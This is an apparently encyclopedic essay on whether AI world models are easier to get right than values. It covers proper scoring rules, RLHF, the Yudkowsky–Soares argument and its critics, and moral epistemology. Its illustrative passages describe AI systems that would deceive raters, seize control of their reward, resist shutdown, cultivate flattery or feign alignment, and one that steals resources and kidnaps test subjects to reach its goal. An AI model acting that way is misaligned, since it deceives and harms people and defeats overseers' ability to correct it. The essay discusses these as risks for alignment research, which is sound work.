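# Is getting a world model right fundamentally easier than getting values right?

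## World models, values and the feedback each receives

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. Many alignment researchers treat what a system knows and what it aims at as separate problems, and expect the aims to be harder to get right. They usually argue that false beliefs get corrected when they lead to failed predictions, while nothing comparable corrects a wrong aim. Whether this is true depends on how systems acquire knowledge and aims, and on what "right" and "easier" mean.

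A world model is whatever in a system lets it predict what will happen, including the effects of an action. Many kinds of mechanism can serve this function. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on robots and similar agents, applies the term to any learned model that takes in a history and, optionally, some candidate actions, and predicts how the relevant parts of the environment may change. These definitions don't include any judgment about which future is good. In *Business World Model* (2026), an agent simulates possible futures and then selects the action most likely to achieve a given goal, which has to come from outside the world model.

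Values are what a system or person aims at or prefers, as distinct from what it believes. If a delivery robot predicts that a shortcut will take it through a flower bed, that prediction belongs to its world model. Whether it takes the shortcut anyway depends on its values. Engineers also use "value" in a different sense, to mean a numerical estimate of future reward. Lambert (2025) warns in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, that papers in the field often don't distinguish the two senses.

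### Learning from outcomes

Training repeats three steps. The system produces an output. A program computes the loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the target. An algorithm then shifts the system's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, in the direction that would have made the loss slightly smaller.

A predictor's target is what actually happened. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-32B this way on 5,120 yes/no questions about news events. The model saw only articles from before a cutoff date and made four attempts at each question, each ending in a probability. Each attempt's score was the logarithm of the probability it had assigned to the actual outcome, and training made the better-than-average attempts more likely. On 293 further questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the average log loss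 (the same score with its sign reversed) fell from 0.721 to 0.574. Answering 50% to every question gives a log loss of 0.693, so the model was slightly worse than that before training.

The logarithm is there for a reason, which a small example makes clear. Suppose the true chance of rain is 70%. A forecast of 0.7 costs −ln 0.7, or 0.357, if it rains and −ln 0.3, or 1.204, if it stays dry. Rain comes 70% of the time, so the expected loss is 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.3 × 1.204, about 0.61. Other forecasts do worse:

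| Forecast of rain | Loss if it rains | Loss if it stays dry | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.357 | 1.204 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 4.605 | 1.39 |

The same holds for any true chance p. A forecast x has expected loss −p ln x − (1−p) ln(1−x), which has zero slope only at x = p, where the loss is lowest. Exaggerating the chance of rain reduces the loss on rainy days, but on average it increases the total loss on dry days by more.

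Log loss is therefore a proper scoring rule, meaning that stating one's true probability gives the best expected score. This can fail when the forecast affects the outcome, as some forecasts do. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) traces the idea to 1950 work on encouraging honest forecasts, and notes that log loss, under the name cross-entropy, is a common training loss for neural networks. Proper scoring rules also reward gathering information. *AlphaBet* (2026), which applies them to forecasting agents, splits an agent's shortfall into information it failed to gather and information it failed to turn into the right probability, and proves that maximising the score is equivalent to minimising the expected sum of the two.

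Checking a model's answers against facts can still reward guessing. Under ordinary exam marking, a right answer earns one point while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, so the best policy is always to guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) found in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that nine of ten popular AI benchmarks mark answers this way. Developers who tune a model to do well on these benchmarks teach it to guess instead of admitting that it doesn't know.

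What a prediction is checked against also matters. In the first and largest phase of its training, a language model predicts the next word of existing text. The ground truth, meaning the independent fact against which an answer can be checked, is the word that the author wrote. If the texts repeat a popular misconception, a good predictor of text will repeat it too. Even in the news experiment, the predictor was scored against second-hand facts. Another language model used later reports to classify whether each event had happened, and the researchers discarded the unclear cases. That second model could make mistakes, but it was never given the forecasts, so the predictor could not improve its score by influencing it.

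### Learning from judgements

Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and printed the results side by side. No later event will settle which poem is better, the way an election settles who is president. For tasks like this, developers ask people which response is better.

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers start with a model that can already follow instructions, and show people pairs of its answers to the same prompt. From the choices they fit a reward model: a model that learns from human judgements to score outputs, and then stands in for the humans in further training. It gives answer A a score r_A and answer B a score r_B, and the scores yield a probability that a person will prefer A:

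P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

When two options have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% probability of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring option's probability to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the option the person chose.

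A reward model is trained with the same log loss as in the rain example, but it forecasts a person's choice. If 70% of raters prefer A, the loss is smallest when A's score is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points, higher than the alternative's, because the sigmoid converts that lead to 70%. The two kinds of learning differ in what their labels record, and the mathematics gives no reason to call only one of them factual.

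We can observe which answer a rater chose, but that choice is only indirect evidence of whether the answer was good. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer is often just the better of the two, and both may be wrong. People's preferences also change over time, and the way a screen displays the options can sway them. The score itself is a latent variable, a quantity in the model that nobody directly observes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, therefore calls a reward model a proxy, "not an absolute measurement device".

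In the last stage, the system writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the parameters to favour answers that score well. No person has to read these answers. If the reward model overrates something, training pushes the system towards it. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) contrasts this with its own set-up, where the reward is a proper score computed from outcomes, with no learned reward model that could overrate an answer.

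Turtel and colleagues argue that when one language model judges another, it mostly re-examines material the first already had, whereas an outcome provides evidence that did not exist when the forecast was made. Human raters fall somewhere in between, because they have knowledge of their own and can look things up, but usually judge an answer before anyone has acted on it.

Both outcomes and judgements can train world models, and both can train values. Developers train behaviour on mathematics and programming tasks by checking the answers automatically, without a rater. *RENEW* (2026) uses people's preferences between recorded stretches of behaviour to improve a system's model of how its environment responds to actions. Evidence that outcomes teach better than judgements is therefore relevant to whether world models are easier to get right than values, but does not answer that question alone.

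### What "getting values right" can mean

"Getting values right" covers three tasks: knowing what people value, writing it into a specification, and making a system pursue it. Much of the argument about values arises because people have different tasks in mind.

What people value is a fact about the world. Most people, for example, want their mother carried out of a burning building, not thrown out of it. A system that predicts what people say and choose gets feedback on that fact much as it gets feedback on rain. The example comes from Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, which readers often took to mean that machines would struggle to understand human values. Yudkowsky later added a note rejecting that reading. The note says that the complexity of values matters for what one must get an AI to want, and that a superintelligent machine could predict those values well enough.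 Knowledge of people's values is still hard to get. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) observes that behaviour gives only incomplete evidence of the intentions or values behind it. But anyone who claims that world models are easier to get right than values has to count learning what people value as part of building a world model.

A value specification is any rule, reward, text or set of examples meant to define what a system should aim for. Examples include reward models and OpenAI's Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. Writing a specification first requires choosing a target, because a person's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values can conflict. It also requires deciding what to do when people disagree. *What are human values, and how do we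 align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) treats eliciting people's values and reconciling them as two separate tasks, both of which come before training. The standard example of a failed specification is from the film *Fantasia*, where Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room, because his order left out everything else he cared about.

*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) argued that this task had turned out easier than early writers on alignment expected. Answers from GPT-4, then a leading language model, about which outcomes were good or bad were about as reliable as an ordinary person's, so a developer could in principle use them as the specification. This seems a fair point about everyday cases, but it is weaker for a system that searches hard for the highest-scoring outcome, because the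 search may find cases where the answers are wrong.

Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about good outcomes, and making a system pursue the specified aim is a further task. A system can accurately represent what people want and still act on something else. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wrote about the problem early, compared this to humans, who do not give up contraception when they learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction. Researchers often call the problem of specifying the aim outer alignment and the problem of making the system pursue it inner alignment. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) lists this division among the field's usual refinements.

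The tasks also depend on the world model. A robot that has a flawless instruction to avoid hurting anyone, and is fully disposed to follow it, will still hurt people if it mispredicts where they will step.

### What "easier" can mean

Calling one kind of learning easier than another can mean at least five things. It can be easier in one sense but not in another, so evidence for one may have little bearing on the rest.

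- It may need less data. Values do not obviously lose on this count. A few thousand example answers can change a language model's behaviour substantially, according to Lambert, while many facts have to be met one at a time. No pattern lets a model work out a stranger's birthday, and Kalai and colleagues calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after the first phase of training. Of course, changed behaviour is not yet the right behaviour.

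- It may have a unique answer. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable when the data, given enough of it, fix it uniquely. Log loss picks out a single best forecast. Comparisons leave the reward partly open, since adding ten points to every score changes no prediction. And because raters compare answers to the same prompt, their choices do not reveal whether a good answer to one question is worth more than a good answer to another. World models have gaps too: *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* warns that a plausible-looking predicted future does not show that a model has captured what a robot's actions do.

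- Its errors may correct themselves. A forecaster who keeps saying 0.9 when the chance is 0.7 loses an extra 0.15 per forecast on average, for as long as the habit lasts, so more data pushes against the mistake. If raters reliably prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, more ratings from the same people make the mistake firmer. The argument that reality corrects beliefs depends mostly on this sense of the word.

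- It may generalise better, that is, keep behaving as intended in situations not seen in training. The obstacle is distribution shift, a difference between the situations seen in training and those met later. Kalai and colleagues give the question of which is heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead. It looks like an ordinary question about weights and may trip a model that has rarely met a trick one. Trained values face the same obstacle, and only experiments can show which of the two copes with it better.

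- Its mistakes may be cheaper. A bad forecast costs whatever people lose by relying on it, which is often not much. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute imagined a superintelligent system with the goal of curing cancer that steals resources and kidnaps test subjects, and a system would need a very good world model to manage that. On this view an error in values grows more expensive as the system's predictions improve, and could deserve more worry even if it were no more likely than an error of fact. Errors of fact are not always cheap, though: a wrong prediction about whether a dam will hold can drown a town.

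## The argument that reality corrects beliefs but not values

The best-known argument that reality corrects beliefs but not values comes from *AGI Ruin* (2022), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It concerns AI systems far more capable than people. Yudkowsky sets a low bar for success and would accept a system that completes some enormous engineering task with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. He also thinks alignment is possible in principle, and that people would solve it given a hundred years and unlimited retries.

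Yudkowsky concludes that "capabilities generalize further than alignment". In an unfamiliar situation, a capable system will stay competent but may stop aiming at what its designers intended. "Capabilities" is broader than "world model" because it includes skill at planning and acting. The reasoning is clearest for prediction, but it extends to planning because plans tend to fail when the predictions behind them are wrong.

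### Four premises

The argument needs roughly these premises:

1. Questions about the world have a single set of right answers, and training pushes a system towards them.
2. Many different sets of values are stable, and nothing comparable pushes a system towards the intended one.
3. No signal available in training reliably shows whether an output was aligned.
4. General competence has a simple core that training can find, and alignment has none.

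One premise of the argument is that failed predictions correct false beliefs or, in Yudkowsky's phrase, that reality "hits back". Failed predictions also correct bad methods of forming beliefs, since a bad method keeps producing them. These corrections are consistent with each other because they are all about the same world.

Yudkowsky describes values using a utility function, a rule that ranks outcomes by how much an agent wants them. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible and an agent that wants people to flourish could agree on every fact, and neither would discover a mistake in its aims by thinking harder. Training tests only a limited range of cases, and two utility functions that agree on those cases get the same loss however much they differ elsewhere.

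But training data leave gaps in beliefs too, since two world models can agree on every training example and disagree about everything else. The contrast between beliefs and values therefore holds only if new observations keep correcting beliefs after training ends, or if the simplest world model that fits the data is usually right about new cases while the simplest set of values is not.

The premise about signals rests partly on the fact that human raters make mistakes. Suppose raters grade 1,000 answers, and confident-sounding mistakes fool them 30 times. A model that aims at true answers will disagree with the raters those 30 times, so it gets a higher loss than a model that aims for their approval, which can agree with them every time. Yudkowsky adds that a very capable system could raise its score by deceiving the raters or by taking control of whatever records the score. Replacing the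 raters with a sensor doesn't help, because many possible worlds, some of them lethal, can produce the same picture on a webcam.

Training on a flawed signal doesn't necessarily produce a system that wants the signal, though. Training strengthens whatever internal processes led to good scores. If developers penalise a model whenever they catch it lying, it might learn to be honest, or to be honest only in the situations where people usually lie, or something stranger. Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of this debate, gives the example of cocaine, which acts on the brain's reward system but which plenty of people have no wish to take. This weakens the prediction that a system will seize control of its own reward, but the signal is still unreliable because developers can't tell from the score which lesson the model has learned.

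Nate Soares, also of MIRI, develops the premise about a simple core in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), which compares good capabilities to a well that systems slide into from many starting points. Systems learn the same lessons about accurate thinking from different training tasks, much as sums about apples and sums about money rest on the same few laws of arithmetic. The well doesn't determine what a system is trying to achieve, and no similar well pulls its goals towards the designers' preferences. Soares also expects the slide to break alignment that had seemed to work. For example, developers might train a system to accept being switched off, and a more capable version might then work out that it can't achieve its goals once it is off.

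The argument depends heavily on this premise, which has the least support. Nobody has written down the simple core of intelligence, so nobody can compare its length with that of a description of alignment. The description of alignment might even be shorter, because a system that already has a good model of people may need only a pointer to the right part of that model, which could be a small addition. Training the language model GPT-3 cost millions of dollars, while the further training that made it summarise text well cost thousands. That is evidence about behaviour on a familiar task, but it doesn't show whether such a cheap adjustment would hold in unfamiliar ones.

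### The evolution analogy

Yudkowsky and Soares both use human evolution as their main example. Natural selection favoured whatever spread an individual's genes. It produced people who could land on the Moon but who do not care about spreading their genes as an end in itself. Yudkowsky stresses that this is the only known case of an outside selection process producing general intelligence.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects that humanity's sudden jump in ability had causes peculiar to evolution. Humans pass on ideas at a far higher rate than other animals do. Language models already resemble humans in this way, so Pope sees no reason to expect a similar jump from them. Max Harms finds the analogy useful but limited, and points out the more basic difference that evolution wasn't trying to do anything.

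Byrnes tries to repair the analogy by inventing a designer, a demigod called Ev, who wants humans to spread their genes and gives them drives that work well in the Africa of 100,000 years ago. Ev then leaves them alone until 2025 and returns to find ice cream, video games, hormonal birth control and people who take drugs to suppress the hunger Ev gave them. Ev might still be pleased because, as Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace have both argued, humans have not died out and most still want children.

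So the verdict depends on what we think the target was. If it was the number of gene copies, people have drifted a long way from it. Byrnes points out that nobody bids their life savings for the chance to be a sperm donor. If it was food, sex, status and raising children, people still pursue all of these. One case with a disputed result can show that selection sometimes produces competent minds with unintended aims, but it is very little evidence of how often this happens.

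### Mistakes that a system repairs itself

The argument can do without evolution. Two features of machine learning support it more directly.

Becoming more competent helps a model lower its loss on almost any training objective. Developers never know their own training set-up in full, including its mislabelled examples, bugs, and high-scoring strategies that nobody thought of. These flaws often do little harm to a world model. If a developer means to train a model on weather records but loads the Spanish Wikipedia by mistake, the model will forecast the weather poorly, but it will still know more than it did before. Even a model that learns to trick its grader gets practice at clever thinking.

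Intended values have no such margin for error, because a flawed training set-up usually rewards something slightly different from them. A model with a human-like concern for others might spend time wondering whether solving ten million calculus problems is the best use of its effort, and it would score lower than a model with a stranger aim and no such distractions. Raters who like being agreed with will also mark down a sincere model. Training can therefore select against the intended values even on familiar tasks, before any distribution shift.

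The other feature is that competent systems repair their own errors of fact. Suppose that, through a fluke in the training data, a model has learned that the answer to a problem involving logarithms nearly always starts with a 2. Later it needs a logarithm for a program that simulates a suspension bridge. The simulation gives absurd results, so the model looks for the cause and redoes the calculation without relying on its first guess. The model can correct the error without retraining, as long as the error interferes with a task it is trying to do.

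Suppose the examples meant to teach kindness had a comparable flaw, and flattering answers scored slightly higher. The model comes to value being nice, but also making people psychologically dependent on it. It may well notice the second desire, but no program crashes as a result, so whether it treats that desire as a fault depends on its other desires. It might get rid of the flattery, but it might just as easily get rid of the niceness, or blend the two into a new trait that nobody intended.

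People show the same pattern. A surge of adrenaline helps when facing a tiger but gets in the way during a maths test, so people who want to pass learn to calm themselves beforehand. They make no similar effort to realign their desire for sex with reproduction, because the mismatch doesn't stop them from getting anything they want.

This seems the most persuasive version of the argument, since it explains why greater intelligence would repair one kind of error but not the other. It assumes that factual errors eventually interfere with the system's goals, and many never do. More importantly, an error of value becomes an error of fact if the system already has the goal of doing what its designers meant. A model with that goal would treat its flattery as it treated the logarithm, as a misunderstanding to correct. Self-repair can't supply that goal, so everything depends on instilling it well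 enough that it dominates the system's other goals.

### Whether any loss "bites back"

Critics reply that the contrast only reflects what developers choose to measure. Neural networks learn from a loss rather than directly from reality, and a loss can measure anything. If half the examples in training and testing are about doing the right thing, the loss penalizes wrong preferences just as it penalizes wrong facts. The critics are right at least about the mathematics, since a reward model and a weather forecaster can learn from the same log loss.

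Defenders answer with three points about an imaginary AI whose designers want it to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe.

- The AI might end up wanting to calculate digits of pi, and also believe that making diamond is currently the best way to get the chance. It then behaves exactly as intended, and training has no reason to prefer an AI that really wants diamond.
- Skills support one another. Getting better at one Atari game tends to help with other Atari games, but it doesn't make the AI care more about diamond.
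- Partial success creates no pull towards the rest. If training has made the AI fond of carbon atoms, that gives it no extra reason to want them arranged as diamond. Likewise, having half of human values puts a system under no pressure to acquire the other half.

A good reply to the last point is that training often works in stages, with feedback that gets finer as the large mistakes disappear. A model that has learned "don't lie", but not that one may lie to Nazis, will score badly on that case and learn the exception. This is true, but someone has to think of the case and judge it correctly. A system that knows half of physics will keep encountering the other half even if nobody plans it, whereas it will encounter the exceptions to honesty only if a trainer includes them or a user complains.

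More examples don't answer the point about pi. That case concerns making a system pursue the specified aim, and a loss computed from behaviour can't correct a different aim until it changes the behaviour. Penalties from the wider world have a similar limit. People do switch off or retrain systems whose aims they dislike, which puts pressure on values, but they can only do this for aims they can detect. A system could avoid these penalties by changing its aims or by hiding them.

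Developers can also revise a flawed signal once they notice it going wrong, but noticing depends on their own observations and judgement, which are another imperfect signal. Forecasters face a milder version of this problem, because a missed forecast usually shows up even if nobody suspected the model was flawed.

### Understanding, specifying and caring

Much of this debate was about Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* and its claim that GPT-4's moral judgements could serve as a specification of human values. Barnett distinguished this from merely understanding those values. A system might know what people value but lie about it or say nothing, so its knowledge couldn't be used as a specification. GPT-4 gave its judgements openly to anyone who asked. Soares had written in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task",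 and Barnett concluded that MIRI's researchers had overestimated the difficulty of this part of the problem.

Their usual reply was that a system can understand human values without caring about them. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, pointed out that the institute's paper *The Value Learning Problem* had already drawn this distinction in its abstract. But Barnett had drawn it too. The two sides were largely addressing different questions, since Barnett's evidence is about writing a specification and the reply is about making a system pursue one. Bensinger did concede a related point in a remark that Barnett quotes: neither he nor Yudkowsky had predicted that AI would handle language so well so early.

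Defenders of the asymmetry use an example from economics to explain why it could be hard to give a model human values even if it can find them when asked. Developers give an AI a detailed picture of the world economy by training it to reason and look things up, and it fills in the facts they didn't list. An AI that failed to do this would do worse in other subjects too, because a defect in reasoning that causes mistakes in economics will probably cause mistakes in biochemistry. No such shortcut exists for making an AI want a particular state of the economy, because an AI that doesn't care about human welfare can predict the movements of the stars as well as one that does.

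On this view, human values are hard to get right because reality doesn't correct errors in them, and their complexity multiplies that difficulty. If that is right, Barnett's evidence should still matter somewhat, because a good specification removes part of the difficulty that complexity multiplies.

A year later, Barnett restated the point in terms of behaviour. Around 2015, many writers expected an AI to follow its stated goal literally, with disastrous results, but language models usually do what the user meant. This is better evidence than good answers to moral questions, because it concerns what systems do as well as what they know. It doesn't exclude a case like the lover of pi, which would also do what the user meant for as long as that served its aims. But if every instance of good behaviour is compatible with bad aims, good behaviour can't be evidence for bad aims either, so anyone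 who suspects them needs some other reason.

### Whether judging is easier than doing

Beren Millidge and Pope have argued the reverse, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. In Byrnes's summary, their main point is that people generally find it easier to know what they want than to make it happen. For example, Byrnes does not know how to make a super-plague but is firmly against making one. If an AI can learn such preferences, they could guide it in situations that neither it nor its trainers yet know how to bring about.

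Several considerations support this view, and they bear on different tasks.

- Reward models are cheap. Often a reward model is only a small layer on top of a large language model, which does most of the work. This suggests that a good world model already contains most of what is needed to recognise what people like. It is evidence about knowing values and specifying them. It shows less about how the reward model will hold up against a much more powerful system's search for high scores.

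- Caution is simple where values are concerned. A system that is unsure whether an outcome is good can assume that it is bad, and will usually be fine. A system that is unsure how to act has no such rule, because it often has to try things in order to learn. The rule works only when the system recognises that it is unsure, however. The model that valued flattery had no doubts about it.

- Checking is often easier than producing, as with mathematical proofs. The comparison holds best when everything relevant is on the page. Yudkowsky argues that plans from a very capable system would not be like this, because their effects pass through a world that people understand only in part. Someone shown the design of an air conditioner in the thirteenth century would not have been able to tell that cold air would come out. People can judge a described outcome far more easily than they can tell which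 outcome a plan will have.

- People seldom go wrong by mistaking bad outcomes for good ones. More often they don't know what they want or can't get it. That seems a reasonable description of ordinary life, though ordinary life rarely offers options as strange as those a very capable system might create.

- Children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they can bring it about. This shows that having preferences comes early and easily. It doesn't show that children want what their parents want them to want, and that is the closer parallel to alignment.

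These five considerations make a good case that knowing what people value will not be the bottleneck, and a fair case that specifying those values will be easier than early writers feared. They are less relevant to making a system pursue the values specified. Someone who accepts all five would still have to choose whose values to use and work out how training instils them in an agent.

Byrnes tries to reconcile the two views by asking how much a system does without people. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, because they generate ideas, select the good ones and build on them. A system that did this by itself would keep inventing new technologies and new options, and so would create its own distribution shift. The world would still provide ground truth about which ideas were true and which plans worked, but not about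 which results were good.

Byrnes's account of the cycle makes the contrast between beliefs and values less sharp. Byrnes gives a large role to discernment, a sense of whether ideas are plausible, elegant and consistent. Human mathematicians built their subject this way, without software to check their proofs. Inconsistency can also count against a moral view, so values are not wholly without a check. A consistent set of bad values would pass that check, but a consistent false theory can also survive for a long time if nobody runs the experiment.

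The optimistic view looks sound if people take part in every turn of the cycle, because they can then state their preferences about each new option as it arises. Byrnes thinks people used language models this way in 2025 but doubts that this will last. Another hope is that a system's good motives will persist while it applies its inventiveness to its task. Byrnes regards this as an open question, since the system might also invent new ways of satisfying its own drives. A third hope is that developers can do better than Ev, who could not inspect human minds or supervise humans along the way. Byrnes grants this but remains pessimistic, adding "although who knows".

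Byrnes also worries about the choice of target. Governments fund research on dangerous viruses, and Byrnes thinks the risks of this research far exceed its benefits. An AI that faithfully served those governments' preferences would help with the research. To talk them out of it, an AI would need some other source of good judgement, which human feedback might not provide. Learning people's preferences perfectly would not settle which of these AIs to build.

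### Predictions that current systems cannot test

Both sides expect similar behavior from systems before any sudden jump in ability. Soares describes an imaginary company, OpenMind, whose systems follow instructions in plain English, allow themselves to be removed from games when told, and answer moral questions correctly. The company concludes that alignment was easy. Then one of its systems becomes far more capable, and its alignment fails even though its skills carry over. An optimist would also have predicted everything before that failure.

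Soares therefore says in advance that good answers to moral questions are not much evidence either way. Chimps follow human cues better than squirrels do, but a more intelligent chimp isn't therefore more likely than a more intelligent squirrel to give up its hunger drive for the sake of its genes. Soares admits that this gives the view an "inconvenient property": people who doubt it now are likely to keep doubting it until it is too late. A technical understanding of how intelligence works could change Soares's mind. So could seeing systems pass certain thresholds of ability without the predicted failure, though Soares can't specify the thresholds. Byrnes likewise calls the arguments on both sides untested, because they concern a kind of autonomous learning that AI systems did not yet have in 2025.

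If success in today's systems doesn't count against the pessimists' view, then failure in those systems shouldn't count for it, unless the failure comes from the mechanism they describe. Experiments can already test parts of that mechanism, such as whether trained values carry over to new situations and whether models detect and correct their own factual errors more readily than their flawed aims.

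The dispute depends on quantities that can't be determined by argument alone, including how often raters reward something other than what they intended and how strongly training favours simple aims over the intended ones. The lack of automatic correction matters a great deal if systems start far from the intended values and drift further, but it matters little if they start close and people keep correcting them. Yudkowsky and Millidge could agree on every step of the reasoning above and still disagree about which of these cases to expect.

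## Whether moral claims answer to observation

Philosophers have long asked whether anything in the world can show a moral claim to be mistaken, as a failed experiment can count against a claim in physics. If so, wrong values might be corrected much as false beliefs are. Otherwise, better training signals will not remove the asymmetry between learning facts and learning values, because they could measure only people's opinions.

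### Oughts and shopping lists

David Hume observed in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morality move without explanation from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be. Philosophers usually draw the lesson that purely factual premises never entail a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. "This drug stops the pain" does not entail that a doctor ought to give it, unless we add the premise that doctors ought to stop pain.

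Hume's point that observations don't entail moral claims does not rule out their supporting moral claims indirectly. No list of vapour trails and meter readings entails that protons exist, either. Physicists believe in protons because protons are the best explanation of those observations, and moral claims might be supported in the same way.

G. E. M. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) contrasts a man's shopping list with the record a detective makes of what he buys. If butter is on both but the man bought margarine, the detective should correct the record. It would be absurd for the man to correct his list in the same way, since the mistake lies in what he bought. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. A belief is at fault when it doesn't match the world, but an unmet desire isn't, and the person who has it tries to change the world.

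Direction of fit explains why an agent that wants paperclips learns nothing about its aims from a shortage of paperclips. But a shopping list can still be bad if the man has put something on it that will make him ill. The sentence "burning that cat is wrong" is phrased as a statement of fact, like the detective's record. The philosophers below disagree about whether it actually records anything.

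### A proton and a burning cat

The best-known argument that morality lacks the evidence science has is in *Ethics and observation* (Harman, 1977). *Ethics and observation* grants that people do test moral principles, such as the principle that one should always save five lives rather than one. Following that principle is sensible when a doctor can treat either one badly injured patient or five others, but terrible when a doctor could save five patients by cutting up a healthy man and sharing out his organs. Physicists also run thought experiments, comparing a hypothesis with their trained sense of what would happen.

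Harman also allows that people can, in a sense, see wrongness. Someone who turns a corner and finds children setting fire to a cat doesn't have to work out that this is wrong. Seeing that it is wrong requires moral concepts, just as seeing that a cat is on fire requires concepts of cats and fire.

The difference lies in what explains the observation. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." The thought supports the physicist's theory because the best explanation of it includes a real proton, which caused the trail. If training and expectation would have produced the same thought without a proton, the thought would not be evidence for one. We can explain the onlooker's judgement by citing the children, the cat, the fire and an upbringing that taught the onlooker to hate cruelty. We do not seem to need the further fact that the act was wrong, so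 the judgement is evidence about the onlooker.

Harman replies that even if the children burned the cat because it was wrong, their belief that it was wrong explains what they did, whether or not the belief was true. Numbers cause nothing either, but physicists need arithmetic to explain their observations, so those observations support arithmetic indirectly. Moral principles lack even this indirect support, because nobody needs them to explain an observation such as a meter reading.

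If Harman is right, a human rater's choice between two AI answers to a moral question shows what the rater approves of, and no improvement in the rating process would make it a measurement of which answer was morally better. A choice between two answers about the capital of Australia can be more like the physicist's thought, because the fact that Canberra is the capital helps explain how the rater knows it.

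Harman leaves open whether there are moral facts. Facts about the average American never explain what we observe of any particular American, but we have good evidence for them because we can define them in terms of facts that do explain such observations. Moral facts might likewise turn out to be complicated facts about people's interests, but nobody has precisely defined them in those terms.

### Whether wrongness explains anything

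Nicholas Sturgeon replied in *Moral explanations* (1985) that moral facts explain many things. One of his examples is Midshipman Woodworth, who was supposed to lead a rescue of the Donner Party, a group trapped in the Sierra Nevada. Sturgeon says Woodworth behaved as he did because he was "no damned good". Another example is the timing of opposition to slavery. Slavery was very old, but vigorous and fairly widespread moral opposition first arose in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, mainly in Britain, France and the parts of North America that spoke their languages. Sturgeon explains this partly by the moral fact that North American slavery was much worse than earlier forms in Latin America.

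MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture handout *Sturgeon, “Moral Explanations”* sets out the test behind these examples. If the wrongness of burning the cat were irrelevant to the onlooker's judgement, the onlooker would have made the same judgement had the act not been wrong. But for the act not to be wrong, the children would have had to do something else, such as stroke the cat, and then the onlooker would not have condemned them. Some judgements fail this test. A person who hates children and condemns whatever they do would have condemned the stroking too, so wrongness does not explain that person's opinion.

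Harman might instead compare the burning of the cat with an identical burning that somehow wasn't wrong. The onlooker would still condemn it. Sturgeon grants this but points out that the same is true of the physicist. If physics were wildly mistaken and vapor trails had nothing to do with protons, the physicist would still take one to be the trail of a proton.

Pomona College's *Reply to Harman* (2022) defends Harman by arguing that Woodworth's vanity, indecision, unreliability and indifference to the people he was meant to help fully explain his conduct. Adding that he was a bad person explains nothing more. Passing Sturgeon's test isn't enough to show that his badness explains anything, because things that explain nothing can also pass. For example, if a tree that fell on a house had cast a shorter shadow, it would have done less damage, but the shadow didn't cause the damage. Sturgeon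 answers that Woodworth's badness consists in his bad traits, just as water consists of H2O, and that people discover both identities and could be wrong about them.

Given that answer, Sturgeon still has to explain how people make such discoveries, and the asymmetry depends more on that explanation than on who is right about Woodworth. Crowds in early modern Paris burned cats for entertainment. If we are right about cruelty, their moral observations were reliably wrong. A physicist with a bad theory will also misread vapour trails, but the theory makes further predictions, such as how a magnet will bend the trail, and even people who believe the theory can see those predictions fail. It is hard to say what failed prediction could have shown the Parisians their mistake. Sturgeon shows that moral judgements can track moral facts once the background assumptions are right, but he does not show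 what corrects those assumptions when they are wrong.

### Unrest as an error signal

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, tries to show how experience could correct moral claims. Railton holds that any fact that helps explain our experience must be independent of what we think about it and must affect us in ways that shape what we think and do. Railton calls the second condition feedback.

The simplest case is one person's own good. Lonnie, a traveller, feels wretched and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. Railton defines what is good for a person as, roughly, what a fully informed version of that person would want their actual self to want. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. Lonnie drinks the milk and feels worse. Later he buys 7-Up because the sign looks familiar, and he feels better. After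 several trips like this he comes to want clear drinks when he is ill, though he may never understand why.

So experience can correct a desire, through the same cycle of attempt, result and adjustment that trains a predictor. But experience corrected Lonnie's taste for milk only because he already minded feeling ill. Like the flawed logarithm in the last section, the craving got in the way of something else he wanted. The mechanism is also unreliable. Railton thinks people quite often live a normal life without ever recognising some of their most fundamental interests.

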